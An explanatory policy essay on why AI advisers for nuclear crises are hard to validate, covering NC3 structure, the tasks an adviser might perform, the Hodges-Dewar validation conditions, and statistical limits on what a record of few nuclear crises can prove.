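# Validating AI advisers for nuclear crises without real crises to test them on

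## What an AI adviser would do in a nuclear crisis and what it means to validate one

An AI adviser is software that gives assessments, forecasts or recommendations to decision-makers but does not itself decide or launch anything. A nuclear crisis is a confrontation involving at least one nuclear-armed state in which nuclear use is a real possibility. Militaries already use AI to analyse intelligence and plan conventional operations, and the United States is modernising the systems through which its President would learn of a nuclear attack and order a response. Some of the new software may end up giving advice in a nuclear crisis. But no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only a handful of crises have come close to nuclear use, so nobody can check an adviser's nuclear advice against a long record of what turned out right.

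In a January 2025 debate hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked what data set anyone would use to train an AI for nuclear war. "Thankfully, we don't have one," he answered (CSIS, *PONI Live Debate*, 2025). He was debating Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, on whether the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in its nuclear command systems. Scharre argued that AI that learns from examples does badly when a situation differs from them, though how badly is disputed, and that a nuclear crisis would differ from all of them. The software would therefore be least trustworthy when leaders needed it most. It might also work well through years of peace, win its operators' trust, and then fail.

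Mineiro argued that AI could give the President more time to decide by classifying a detected object and working out its flight path faster. An intercontinental missile takes roughly 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and every minute staff spend working out what the sensors have picked up is one the President cannot spend considering the consequences of firing back. She would use AI almost everywhere in the system, including in planning and wargames, but would not let it release weapons automatically. She agreed that nobody has training data for nuclear use and hoped that nobody ever would. She had in mind AI that finds patterns in huge volumes of sensor data. She was much less enthusiastic about AI that generates content, and did not expect software to draft the response to an attack.

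The two agreed on more than the debate format suggested. Scharre was happy to let AI land aircraft or identify a mobile missile launcher in a photograph, because people have plenty of data on those tasks and agree on what a right answer looks like. Neither wanted a machine to order a launch. They disagreed about AI's role in the information and recommendations that reach a leader before the decision. Scharre called buying time an admirable goal and accepted that an algorithm might give slightly earlier warning. But he questioned whether this would improve decisions, since leaders who do not know whether to believe the warning have one more uncertainty to deal with.

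### Who advises a leader, and how long they have

In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. Before any such order, operators watch the sensors, officers in command centres judge whether a warning is real, and military commanders and civilian officials lay out the options. Other states arrange this differently. India has a Political Council led by the prime minister and supported by an Executive Council, and Pakistan has a National Command Authority, also led by its prime minister.

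Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, radio links, command posts, procedures and staff that connect these people to each other and to the weapons. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that the American version alone has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council, told the ChinaTalk podcast in *Nukes and AI* that NC3 also includes the people who advise the President.

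The half hour in Mineiro's argument fits only one kind of crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) writes that a leader who means to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, may have only minutes, while in other scenarios leaders may deliberate for days or weeks. *Beijing Sounds the Alarm*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, summarises a New York Times investigation in which Chinese researchers fear that American AI could cut decision time from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. That figure is a worry about future capabilities, not a measurement. An adviser for a decision of a few minutes would do quite different work from an adviser for a two-week standoff, and evidence about one would be of little use in judging the other.

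Saltini and colleagues describe roughly this sequence for a missile attack. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket. The American system raises an alert only when a second, independent kind of sensor, such as a ground radar, has also detected the threat. The alert goes to a command centre, where senior officials check it against whatever else they know. Decision-support software calculates where and when each missile will land and shows commanders possible responses. Targeting software updates the list of targets.

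An AI adviser would mostly be used in the middle of this chain, between the warning and the order. It might estimate how likely it is that the attack is real, suggest what the adversary intends, or recommend one response over another. It might also be used well outside NC3. For example, an intelligence analyst might ask a chatbot to summarise reports, and the summary might go into an assessment that reaches the President. Shanahan regards chatbots of this kind as arguably the more immediate and underestimated risk, partly because senior leaders may not know that AI shaped what they are reading.

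Three kinds of software could do some of this work:

- A rule-based system reaches its conclusions through rules or weights that people wrote. An early-warning system that raises an alert whenever a heat signature passes a preset threshold works this way.
- A predictive system learns from past examples to give a label or a probability for a fixed set of inputs. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile.
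- A generative system produces open-ended text or other content. The ones that matter here are mostly large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which can write an entire briefing with a recommendation at the end.

### What validation means

Suppose a weather forecaster announces every evening the chance of rain for the next day. Whether it rains is the ground truth, the independently known fact or outcome used to score an output. After a year there are 365 scored forecasts, and anyone can check whether it rained on about seven in ten of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain.

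Validating a system means showing that its outputs fit the real situation well enough for a stated use. A weather forecaster's record may be good enough to validate their forecasts for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but far too poor for deciding whether to launch a space rocket. Similarly, evidence that an AI adviser summarises intelligence reports accurately would not validate it for recommending a response to an attack.

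Verification is different from validation and usually easier. It means showing that engineers built a system as specified, whether or not the specification fits the world. Engineers can verify a weather forecasting program by confirming that it solves the equations in its design document, but the program may still forecast badly because the equations leave out the mountains. Similarly, they can verify the software for the two-sensor rule in the American warning system by feeding in simulated signals and confirming that one sensor alone never triggers an alert and that two together always do. Validating the rule would mean showing that agreement between two sensors separates attacks from false alarms during a war scare. Simulated signals cannot show this, because the engineers chose them.

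Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system learned or passed its tests and the conditions in which people use it. If the forecaster moved from Amsterdam to a monsoon coast, the 365 scores would lose most of their value, even though they were accurate for Amsterdam. Scharre's warning about peacetime reliability concerns distribution shift. An adviser would earn its record on quiet days, in exercises and on test launches, but its users would turn to it while an adversary was jamming sensors, moving forces and lying.

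Ground truth is also much easier to get for some questions than for others. Agahi distinguishes detecting a missile launch from determining whether the launch is a genuine threat, which requires understanding the political and military context. A launch is a physical event that other instruments can confirm, but it may take decades to learn whether the other side's leader was bluffing, if anyone ever does.

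### What is publicly known in late 2026

The public evidence is thin, and experts interpret it differently. Mineiro stated as fact that AI tools already run through nearly all of NC3, from the design of its chips to the analysis of missile-warning data. Eight months later Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state even intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Part of this disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. Mineiro was using a definition from US law that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which includes much old software. Agahi describes the technology in existing early-warning systems as semi-automated.

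Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has begun. They acknowledge that much of NC3 is secret and that they are inferring this from indirect evidence. That evidence includes a section on AI and NC3 in the 2025 posture statement of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, and the work that OpenAI and Anthropic do with the US nuclear weapons establishment. These are decent reasons to expect AI somewhere in the system, but they do not show that a language model advises anyone during a crisis, since a laboratory can study a model on nuclear questions without putting it in a command post.

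Accounts from 2026 differ on how much priority militaries give nuclear AI. Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that it is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control. Scharre and Depp's account deserves somewhat more weight, at least for the United States, because they are more specific about where the effort is going, while Kimball names no particular system. The newest concrete plan is for warning. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

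The indirect route may already have caused a scare. According to *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* in The Western Journal, an AI-assisted intelligence report in spring 2026 wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying components related to nuclear weapons, and the United States nearly boarded it. The outlet is partisan, though it attributes the story to the US Department of War. One analyst it quotes said that, going by public reports, someone had apparently used a chatbot to help write the document. If so, the tool was an ordinary office product not designed for intelligence reporting.

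The public does not know whether any state uses a generative system to write assessments or recommendations for a leader in a nuclear crisis, or what tests such a system has had to pass. Saltini and colleagues report that American command centres already have decision-assistance software that presents options and their consequences under time pressure, but they do not describe how it was validated.

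Governments have been more forthcoming about the final decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged in some form to keep humans in control, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*; Israel and North Korea are the two missing from its list. The wording varies a good deal:

| State | What the pledge covers |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
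| United Kingdom, France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | A decisive role for human involvement and judgment in the nuclear field |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control |
| Pakistan | Support for the principle of meaningful human control over decisions on use |

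The American, British and French texts go furthest, because they also cover informing a decision. But they require a human to be involved, and a staff officer who reads an AI's recommendation and passes it upward would seem to satisfy them. Chris McGuire, who worked on the subject in the Biden White House, described a similar limit in the 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on AI, which recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. He told ChinaTalk that people sometimes misstate this as "no AI in NC3", which is "profoundly wrong". He wants AI throughout the system, with the decision to use the weapons left to the President. In *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, the European Leadership Network goes further than the pledges, arguing that leaders should know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time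 to ignore it. The Arms Control Association notes that the states currently have no agreed rules on AI tools in nuclear operations. The pledges allow AI to give advice, and none requires it to be validated first.

### Missing training data and missing test data

Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, a news report on the debate, put Scharre's question about the training set right under its headline. A point he made later in the event got less attention. Developers can test self-driving cars on the same roads where the cars will have to work, he said in the CSIS transcript. There have been accidents, and he doubted that anyone could have developed safe cars without them. Nobody can test a nuclear adviser in real crises in this way.

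The question about the data set concerns a shortage of cases to learn from, while the remark about roads concerns a shortage of cases to test on. A remedy for the first shortage often does nothing for the second, though the two are easy to confuse because both result from the absence of nuclear war.

Former officials could write rules for when to believe a warning of attack, and the resulting rule-based adviser would need no training data. They would still need crises to show that the rules lead to good advice in one. A large language model trained on histories, memoirs and strategy textbooks can write a fluent recommendation without having been trained on a data set of nuclear wars, but its fluency is not evidence that the recommendation is good.

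Simulated data have the same problem. A team could try to make up for the shortage of real crises by training a predictive system on ten thousand simulated ones. If it then tests the system on a thousand more from the same simulator, a high score shows that the system has learned the simulator, but nobody has checked whether the simulator resembles a real confrontation. Real cases are hard to use for both training and testing. If the builders train their system on the Cuban missile crisis, its later success on that crisis may only reflect memorization. With thousands of real crises, they could set some aside for testing, but there have been far too few to do this comfortably.

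One possible answer to Scharre's question about the data set is to build an adviser that does not need the data. That would not answer his point about the roads, which applies to every adviser, including human ones. Breaking Defense notes that the lack of nuclear wars is a problem for human analysts too. This is a fair reply to anyone who would hold software to a standard that no general or diplomat has ever met, but it does not validate the software. It means only that leaders would be choosing between advisers with no record in nuclear war.

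Some of an AI adviser's tasks are easier to test without a real crisis than others. Mineiro's best example, working out a missile's flight path, is the easiest, because states test missiles and launch space rockets in peacetime and everyone can find out afterwards where they went. Recommending whether to fire back has no peacetime equivalent to test on.

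## Splitting the adviser's work into tasks that can and cannot be tested

A vendor could sell software that both calculates a missile's flight path and recommends whether to fire back, and call it "decision support". If the vendor claims to have validated the software, a buyer should ask which task the claim covers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) similarly recommends that people "specify the function, specify the system, specify the human role" before judging the risks. It summarises a roundtable of more than 60 people from government, think tanks, universities and industry, who found that debate becomes unproductive when people treat "AI" as a single thing.

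The participants listed eight functions that AI could have in nuclear forces. Four keep the weapons and the organisation running: research and development, communications, diagnostics and maintenance, and force management (including training and logistics). An AI adviser would work mainly in three others: situation monitoring (including early warning), decision-making (including advice to the President), and planning (including drafting operational plans and auditing targeting procedures). The last is force direction, which at its extreme means software with the authority to launch, which would no longer be an adviser.

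Roundtable participants thought that AI in research and development might carry less risk, and that AI in decision support could carry extreme risk. But a use can be risky and still be easy to test. An error in launch detection could be catastrophic, for example, yet launch detection is fairly easy to test. The functions are also too broad to test as they stand. Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT who wrote a background paper for the roundtable, notes that situation monitoring covers everything from early warning to assessing general geopolitical developments. It is more useful to divide an adviser's work into five narrower tasks: detecting and classifying a launch, merging intelligence reports, forecasting the adversary's next move, generating options, and recommending one of them.

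### Detecting and classifying a launch

The correct answers here are physical facts about whether a rocket was launched, what type it was, and where it came down. The state that launched it knows immediately, other sensors can usually confirm the launch within minutes, and the point of impact is known within the hour.

Long suggests that AI could speed up warning by comparing new infrared and radar readings with records of earlier launches. Missile tests and space launches have produced many such records, so developers could train a system on some and test it on the rest.

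However, nobody has ever fired hundreds of intercontinental missiles at once, so the record contains no satellite data from a mass nuclear attack. Data from salvos of shorter-range missiles in conventional wars help a little. A system could classify every individual launch correctly and still be untested on the mass attack it is supposed to detect.

Days without a launch are test cases too, because on those days the system should raise no alarm. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), an article for the British think tank Chatham House, describes the best-known false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that the alarm was false, because he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and he knew that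 the system was new.

Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk in today's semi-automated system. He gives no figures, but researchers could check this by running both systems on the same recorded sensor data and counting false alarms, although a convincing count might require a very long record.

### Merging intelligence reports

A summary can be faithful to the reports behind it and still be wrong about the world. Anyone who has the original reports can check whether it is faithful, often on the same day, and intelligence agencies have vast numbers of ordinary reports to practise on. Checking whether the summary is true requires facts that the adversary is trying to hide, which may come out a week later through another source, decades later through an archive, or never.

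The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, shows how long this can take even when the evidence is good. American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the explosion. According to Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote the roundtable's other background paper, analysts still disagreed about whether the particles came from a weapon or a man-made accident, and President Truman seems to have doubted that the Soviets had the bomb well after 1949. If the United States had tested a machine for merging intelligence that year, it would have had to score the machine against an answer that its own experts disputed.

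The analysis of satellite images is easier to test. Long reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already uses machine learning for much of its initial analysis of them. He says this has not produced risky results so far and may prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. If software labels a building as a warehouse, other evidence can usually settle whether the label is correct, but it is much harder to find out why missile crews have gathered outside.

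Long also suggests adding intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness and patrol patterns to the assessment of a possible missile attack. This might well help an officer in Petrov's position, but it would combine a task that has good ground truth with one that has poor ground truth. The output would depend partly on an estimate of readiness that nobody could confirm at the time. A good score on past test launches would not show that the software gives that estimate the right weight during a war scare. It would be better to score the sensor reading separately, before the software adds the intelligence.

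### Forecasting the adversary's next move

Suppose an adviser forecasts a 70 per cent chance that the adversary will move missiles towards the border by Friday. On Saturday, satellite images will show whether it did. As with the weather forecaster, one forecast proves little, but evaluators could score a few hundred of them.

Many of the forecasts that leaders want can become impossible to score, depending on what the leaders decide. In his talk *Detecting Model Dependence*, the political scientist Gary King (2010) uses the Iraq war to separate forecasts from what-if questions. Whether the United States would still be in Iraq in 2008 was a forecast, so people could check it by waiting. What would have happened if the United States had not invaded is a what-if question, which waiting cannot answer. "If we sink that ship, will they use a nuclear weapon?" starts out as a forecast, but if the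 leader decides to leave the ship alone, it becomes a what-if question that nobody can score.

Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose an adviser warns that an attack is likely, the leader calls the adversary to offer reassurance, and no attack comes. The record would not show whether the forecast was wrong or whether it was right and the call prevented the attack.

Ordinary standoffs between states provide a decent number of test cases, but there have been few nuclear crises. Messmer argues that a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one, because nuclear crises are rare and depend heavily on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. This seems right, although she does not cite a test of it. It is therefore unknown how far a good forecasting record on border clashes or sanctions extends to nuclear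 threats.

### Generating options

A good list of options contains only options that would work as described and includes every one the leader would have wanted to consider. These two requirements need very different tests.

Planners can check in peacetime whether an option is feasible, such as whether a bomber has enough fuel for its route or a submarine is close enough to its target. Long notes that planners often use modelling tools for bomber routes already, and he thinks AI could help with adaptive planning, which means preparing new options during a crisis, beyond those in the existing plans. He also describes a case that is almost entirely a matter of calculation. If a missile fails at launch, software could work out whether another missile can cover the same target and whether using it would leave some other target uncovered. A staff with enough time could check the result by hand.

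Evaluators cannot check in the same way whether the list is complete. They can notice that the software left out a phone call to the other side's leader only if they think of the call themselves. A panel of experienced officials would catch some omissions and miss others. Omissions matter because a leader with ten minutes to decide will mostly choose from the list on the screen. A list of four kinds of military strike steers the leader towards a strike, even if all four descriptions are accurate and the software makes no recommendation.

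Military staffs write plans all the time, so there are plenty of cases for testing feasibility. Leaders have very rarely chosen from a list of options in a nuclear crisis, and the few cases that exist mainly show what followed from the option they chose.

### Recommending one

Let V(a) be how well things turn out if the leader chooses option a. Recommending a was correct if V(a) is at least as high as V(b) for every other available option b. But the leader can choose only one option, so if there were four, we observe one value and never learn the other three.

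Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Justifying Models*, a chapter of the textbook *Integrated Inferences*, credits the name to Paul Holland (1986). Medicine has the same problem, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Doctors instead estimate the drug's average effect by giving it to hundreds of patients chosen at random and comparing their average health with that of similar patients who did not get it. They still don't learn the effect on any one patient. Leaders do not choose between a blockade and an air strike at random, and there have not been hundreds of similar nuclear crises to average over.

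In 1962 President Kennedy responded to the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade rather than an air strike, and the crisis ended without nuclear war. That outcome alone does not establish that an adviser who recommended the blockade was right, though many people conclude this and may be correct. If the blockade had carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war and the air strike 5 per cent, the blockade would have been the worse choice by that measure, yet the crisis would still most likely have ended peacefully. Hardly any historian would defend those numbers, but they would reject them because of what they believe about Soviet decision-making, not because the crisis ended peacefully. *Justifying Models* warns that when researchers study a single case, their starting beliefs are critical, and their conclusions may amount to little more than applying their own model to that case. Similarly,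 an evaluator who marks an adviser's 1962 recommendation as correct may be doing little more than applying their own beliefs about the crisis.

False alarms are a partial exception. Evaluators can tell that a Soviet launch in 1983 would have been a terrible mistake without seeing its outcome, because there were no American missiles to respond to. In such cases they can judge a recommendation by a physical fact, which is harder to do when the threat is real.

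Software can move from tasks that are easy to test to recommending courses of action without anyone quite deciding that it should. Long imagines a series of upgrades to the Black Book, a binder of reference material that helps the President make nuclear decisions under time pressure. The same information could be put on a tablet, then linked to databases. Next, the software could predict what information the President wanted but did not know how to ask for. Finally, it could recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk.

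The available evidence also gets weaker from one task to the next. A tester can compare the tablet with the binder page by page, and could at least ask users in an exercise whether the guessing feature gave them what they needed. There is no equivalent check on the recommendation. Long imagines that the software would base it on objective parameters that people define in advance. Engineers could verify that the software applies those parameters correctly, but that would not validate the advice.

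### Four conditions for a test

James Hodges and James Dewar, two analysts at the RAND Corporation, tried to say in general when anyone can validate a model. In *Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (1992) they set out four conditions:

1. People can observe and measure the situation that the model describes.
2. The structure of the situation stays the same over time.
3. The situation also stays the same when conditions that the model leaves out vary.
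4. People can collect ample data for testing the model's predictions.

All four conditions have to hold. If they do, a test could show whether the model is good, but the model could still be bad.

Researchers have applied the conditions to long-range energy forecasts, which share some of the difficulties of nuclear advice. *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (2020) concludes that models of the energy economy fail the first three. Future energy prices are measurable, for example, but nobody can check a forecast for several decades ahead until those decades have passed. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) had faulted such forecasts only on the second and third conditions, but also judged them impossible to validate.

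*Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020) covers a period when the structure of the British electricity market changed fundamentally, from coal to natural gas. A simple model built from past data would therefore not have worked. A nuclear rivalry can change just as much when a new leader takes over or one side deploys a new type of missile.

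The entries below show roughly how far each of the five tasks meets the conditions. They are judgements, and the ones marked "partly" are the most open to dispute.

| Task | Observable and measurable | Stable over time | Stable across conditions the model leaves out | Ample data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying a launch | Yes, usually within the hour | Mostly; the physics is fixed, but new missile types appear | Partly; the record covers varied weather, but little jamming | Yes for single launches; none for a mass nuclear attack |
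| Merging intelligence reports | Yes for faithfulness to the reports; late or never for truth | Partly; sources and enemy habits change | No; secrecy and deception change the reports | Yes for routine reports; little from nuclear crises |
| Forecasting the next move | Yes for visible moves; no for intentions or what-if questions | No; leaders, doctrines and weapons change | No; one private message can change the outcome | Yes for ordinary disputes; very little for nuclear crises |
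| Generating options | Yes for feasibility; no for completeness | Partly; forces change, but planners know how | Partly; damage or lost communications can rule options out | Yes for peacetime plans; very little for nuclear crises |
| Recommending one | No; only the chosen option has a visible outcome | No, for the same reasons as forecasting | No, for the same reasons as forecasting | No |

No task meets all four conditions. Even launch detection meets them only when narrowed to classifying a single launch of a familiar missile while the sensors are working normally. The four conditions are probably most useful for narrowing claims in this way. When someone claims to have validated an adviser, the reader can narrow the claim until it meets all four, then ask whether the narrower claim covers what the buyer needs. A claim about merging intelligence might be narrowed to "it summarises routine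 reports faithfully", which could be worth paying for. No version of a claim about recommending a response to an attack meets all four conditions.

Bigelow and Davis (2003) draw a similar line in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, another RAND study. They regard validation as relatively straightforward when a model rests on settled theories and reliable data, and they note that military planners often have neither. The flight of a missile follows settled theory, but Panda points out that experts have argued for decades about how deterrence works and whether anyone can control escalation. Models that don't use AI have the same problem. Hodges (1991) wrote in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* that most of the central models in combat analysis could never be adequately validated, though he thought people could still use them fruitfully.

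An adviser that doesn't meet the conditions still gives answers, and they may look as precise as those of one that does. Hodges and Dewar argue that an unvalidated model gives insight only into the assertions people built into it, not into the real situation.

### Why a good peacetime record does not carry over

Most of the data in the table's last column come from peacetime. Messmer considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge in making AI safe for nuclear decision-making.

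An overall score can hide this difference. An adviser that gives one assessment a day for ten years gives 3,650 in all. If ten of those days fall in a nuclear crisis, and the adviser is wrong on all ten but right on every other day, it still scores 99.7 per cent.

There are at least three reasons to expect worse performance on the crisis days. One is that forces move for different reasons in a crisis. In peacetime, a large group of submarines leaving port together might nearly always mean an exercise, and a system trained on peacetime data would learn to classify it as one. In a crisis, the same movement could be preparation for an attack, a deliberate show of resolve, or an attempt to protect the submarines from attack. The satellite image might look identical in all four cases, but the training data contain few or no examples of the last three.

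The American two-sensor rule works well when the two sensors' faults are unrelated. With independent faults, if each sensor gives a false signal in one out of a thousand checks, both will do so together in about one out of a million. But in a crisis, a single cause, such as a cyberattack, could corrupt both. The chance of a joint error could then be far higher, and years of peacetime operation would not have revealed it.

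Deception is probably the most serious of the three. Unlike weather, an adversary can study an adviser, or guess how it works, and produce the signals it handles worst. Suppose the adviser misreads only one in every thousand possible patterns of troop movement, which would be a very good record if patterns turned up at random. If the adversary can find a pattern the adviser misreads and use it in a crisis, the average error rate is almost useless for predicting what will happen.

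Peacetime evidence still has some value. Gravity works the same way during a war, so a flight-path calculation that has been accurate on test launches should stay accurate as long as its inputs do. Developers can also learn a good deal by switching off sensors, adding noise to signals and hiring people to attack the system, but a real adversary would look for tricks they had not tried.

People also use the system differently in a crisis, which is why the roundtable's advice included the human role. A President with a few minutes and only an AI summary probably cannot catch mistakes that an analyst with an hour and all the original reports could. Messmer gives two examples from conventional war. American Patriot missile defences shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 while under human supervision, and operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, reportedly did not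 have enough time to verify its recommendations. A trial that gives officers all afternoon to check an adviser's work is therefore weak evidence of how many of its mistakes they would catch in ten minutes.

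## Calculating what the real record can prove

If a good peacetime record does not carry over to a crisis, the evidence for an AI adviser would have to come from nuclear crises. No adviser is publicly known to have a crisis record. Even if one had been available in every nuclear crisis so far and had never given bad advice, that record would prove very little, because there have been so few crises.

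### How many nuclear crises there have been

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) explain why one nuclear war in 72 years is a poor basis for estimating the rate at 1 in 72 a year. The Americans had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945 because no other state had nuclear weapons. They also invented the weapons during the war, which cannot happen again. The danger also varies from year to year with international politics.

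Researchers have therefore looked at crises instead. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, used data on 52 "nuclear crisis dyads", or pairs of opposing states, to argue that the side with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, object that the 52 observations come from only 20 crises. Kroenig entered each pair twice, so the Cuban missile crisis appears once as an American victory and once as a Soviet defeat. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare this to an exit poll that lists every voter twice and claims double the sample. Without the duplicates, 26 pairs remain, and some of them come from the same crisis. The 1961 Berlin crisis, for example, produced four of the 52 observations just from pairing the Soviet Union with Britain and with France.

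They also doubt that some of the 20 belong on the list. In 1964 the United States flew Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages held by Soviet-backed rebels, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. Kroenig counts this as an American victory in a nuclear crisis, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviets and they had conceded nothing. Calm advice about the Congo would be little evidence that an adviser could handle the Cuban missile crisis.

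Kroenig took his crises from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, a decades-old academic catalogue. The latest release, *Version 16*, covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, most of which did not involve nuclear weapons. Bell and Macdonald (2019) adapt ICB's definition of a crisis in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*. They define a nuclear crisis as a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states that begins with a disruptive event and makes fighting more likely. This includes the 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam, where they think the risk of nuclear use was low, but excludes Russia's nuclear threats during its invasion of Ukraine, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. A definition that required one nuclear-armed state and a real possibility of nuclear use would probably exclude Doklam and include Russia's threats.

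Baum and colleagues count more broadly, listing 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war, including false alarms. One of them, the Second World War, did become a nuclear war. They do not rate how close the others came, because experts disagree. Some argue that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while others argue that none has come close since 1945.

### What a perfect record would prove

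Suppose an adviser gives disastrous advice in a fraction p of nuclear crises, and that the crises are independent, so a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. Its chance of getting through one crisis without failing is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n crises without failing is (1 − p)^n.

If p were large, a long run without failures would be surprising. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

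(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Twenty crises without a failure give an upper limit of 13.9 per cent. An adviser that fails in one nuclear crisis out of every seven or eight would have about a 5 per cent chance of handling all twenty without a failure. With one failure in the twenty, the limit would rise to about 22 per cent.

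*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) reports a similar limit for general war between the great powers. There had been no such war for 66 years, which is consistent with a yearly chance of zero to 4.4 per cent.

The next table applies the formula to each count. The adviser has a perfect record in every row, and the rows differ only in what is counted.

| What counts as a case | Number of cases | Upper limit on the failure rate |
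|---|---|---|
| Crises in Kroenig's data | 20 | 13.9% |
| Distinct pairs of opponents in those crises | 26 | 10.9% |
| The same pairs, each entered twice | 52 | 5.6% |
| Incidents listed by Baum and colleagues, without the Second World War | 59 | 5.0% |
| All crises in the ICB data, nuclear or not | 512 | 0.6% |

A vendor could therefore lower the limit more than twentyfold without any new evidence about nuclear crises. Anyone who reads that an adviser "performed without error across 512 international crises" should ask how many involved a nuclear threat.

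Even the limit of 0.6 per cent is too high for many purposes. Most people would want an adviser in a nuclear crisis to fail less than once in a thousand times. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 crises without a failure, which means about 12,000 years at one nuclear crisis every four years, or 3,000 years at one a year. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would take 299 crises, and below 10 per cent would take 29, which is more than Kroenig's whole list.

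These figures also assume that evaluators can mark each crisis as a success or a failure, which they often can't do for recommendations.

A buyer may care less about the failure rate itself than about whether leaders do better with the adviser than without it. Suppose that crises go disastrously wrong 2 per cent of the time without the adviser and 1 per cent of the time with it. This would be an enormous improvement, and a government would have good reason to want it. To detect it, researchers would have to assign crises at random to leaders with and without the adviser and compare the results. By the usual standards, they would want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The approximate number of crises needed in each group is

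(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from those two standards. At one crisis every four years, the two groups together would take more than 18,000 years. The experiment would be just as unable to detect that the adviser had doubled the danger from 1 to 2 per cent.

### Why the crises are not independent

The formula treats crises like tosses of the same coin. Real crises differ from coin tosses in several ways, most of which make the true limit higher than the calculated one.

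A software fault tends to appear whenever the same conditions occur. If an adviser always mistakes submarines leaving port for preparation for an attack, perfect results in twenty crises where submarines stayed in port would not reveal the fault. The same leaders and states also appear in more than one crisis, as in the repeated confrontations over Berlin. Suppose the twenty crises form five groups of four, and the adviser would either succeed or fail in all four crises of a group. Then there are only five independent cases, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 14 to 45 per cent.

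Crises also differ in kind. Bell and Macdonald sort them by two questions: whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and how well leaders can control escalation. This gives four types, each with an example:

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders have poor control |
|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive to use nuclear weapons first | Doklam, 2017 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
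| Strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first | Kargil War between India and Pakistan, 1999 | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

They consider the bottom-right type the most dangerous, and their example is a crisis that might happen in the future. If none has ever happened, n is zero and the upper limit on the failure rate is 100 per cent. They expect the Doklam type to be relatively common in crisis data, because leaders are more willing to enter a confrontation they think is fairly safe. An adviser's record would thus contain many easy cases and few or none of the hardest. In Green, Long and colleagues (2019), *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*, two critics accept that there are different types but propose another way of coding them, so even the number of past cases of each type is unsettled.

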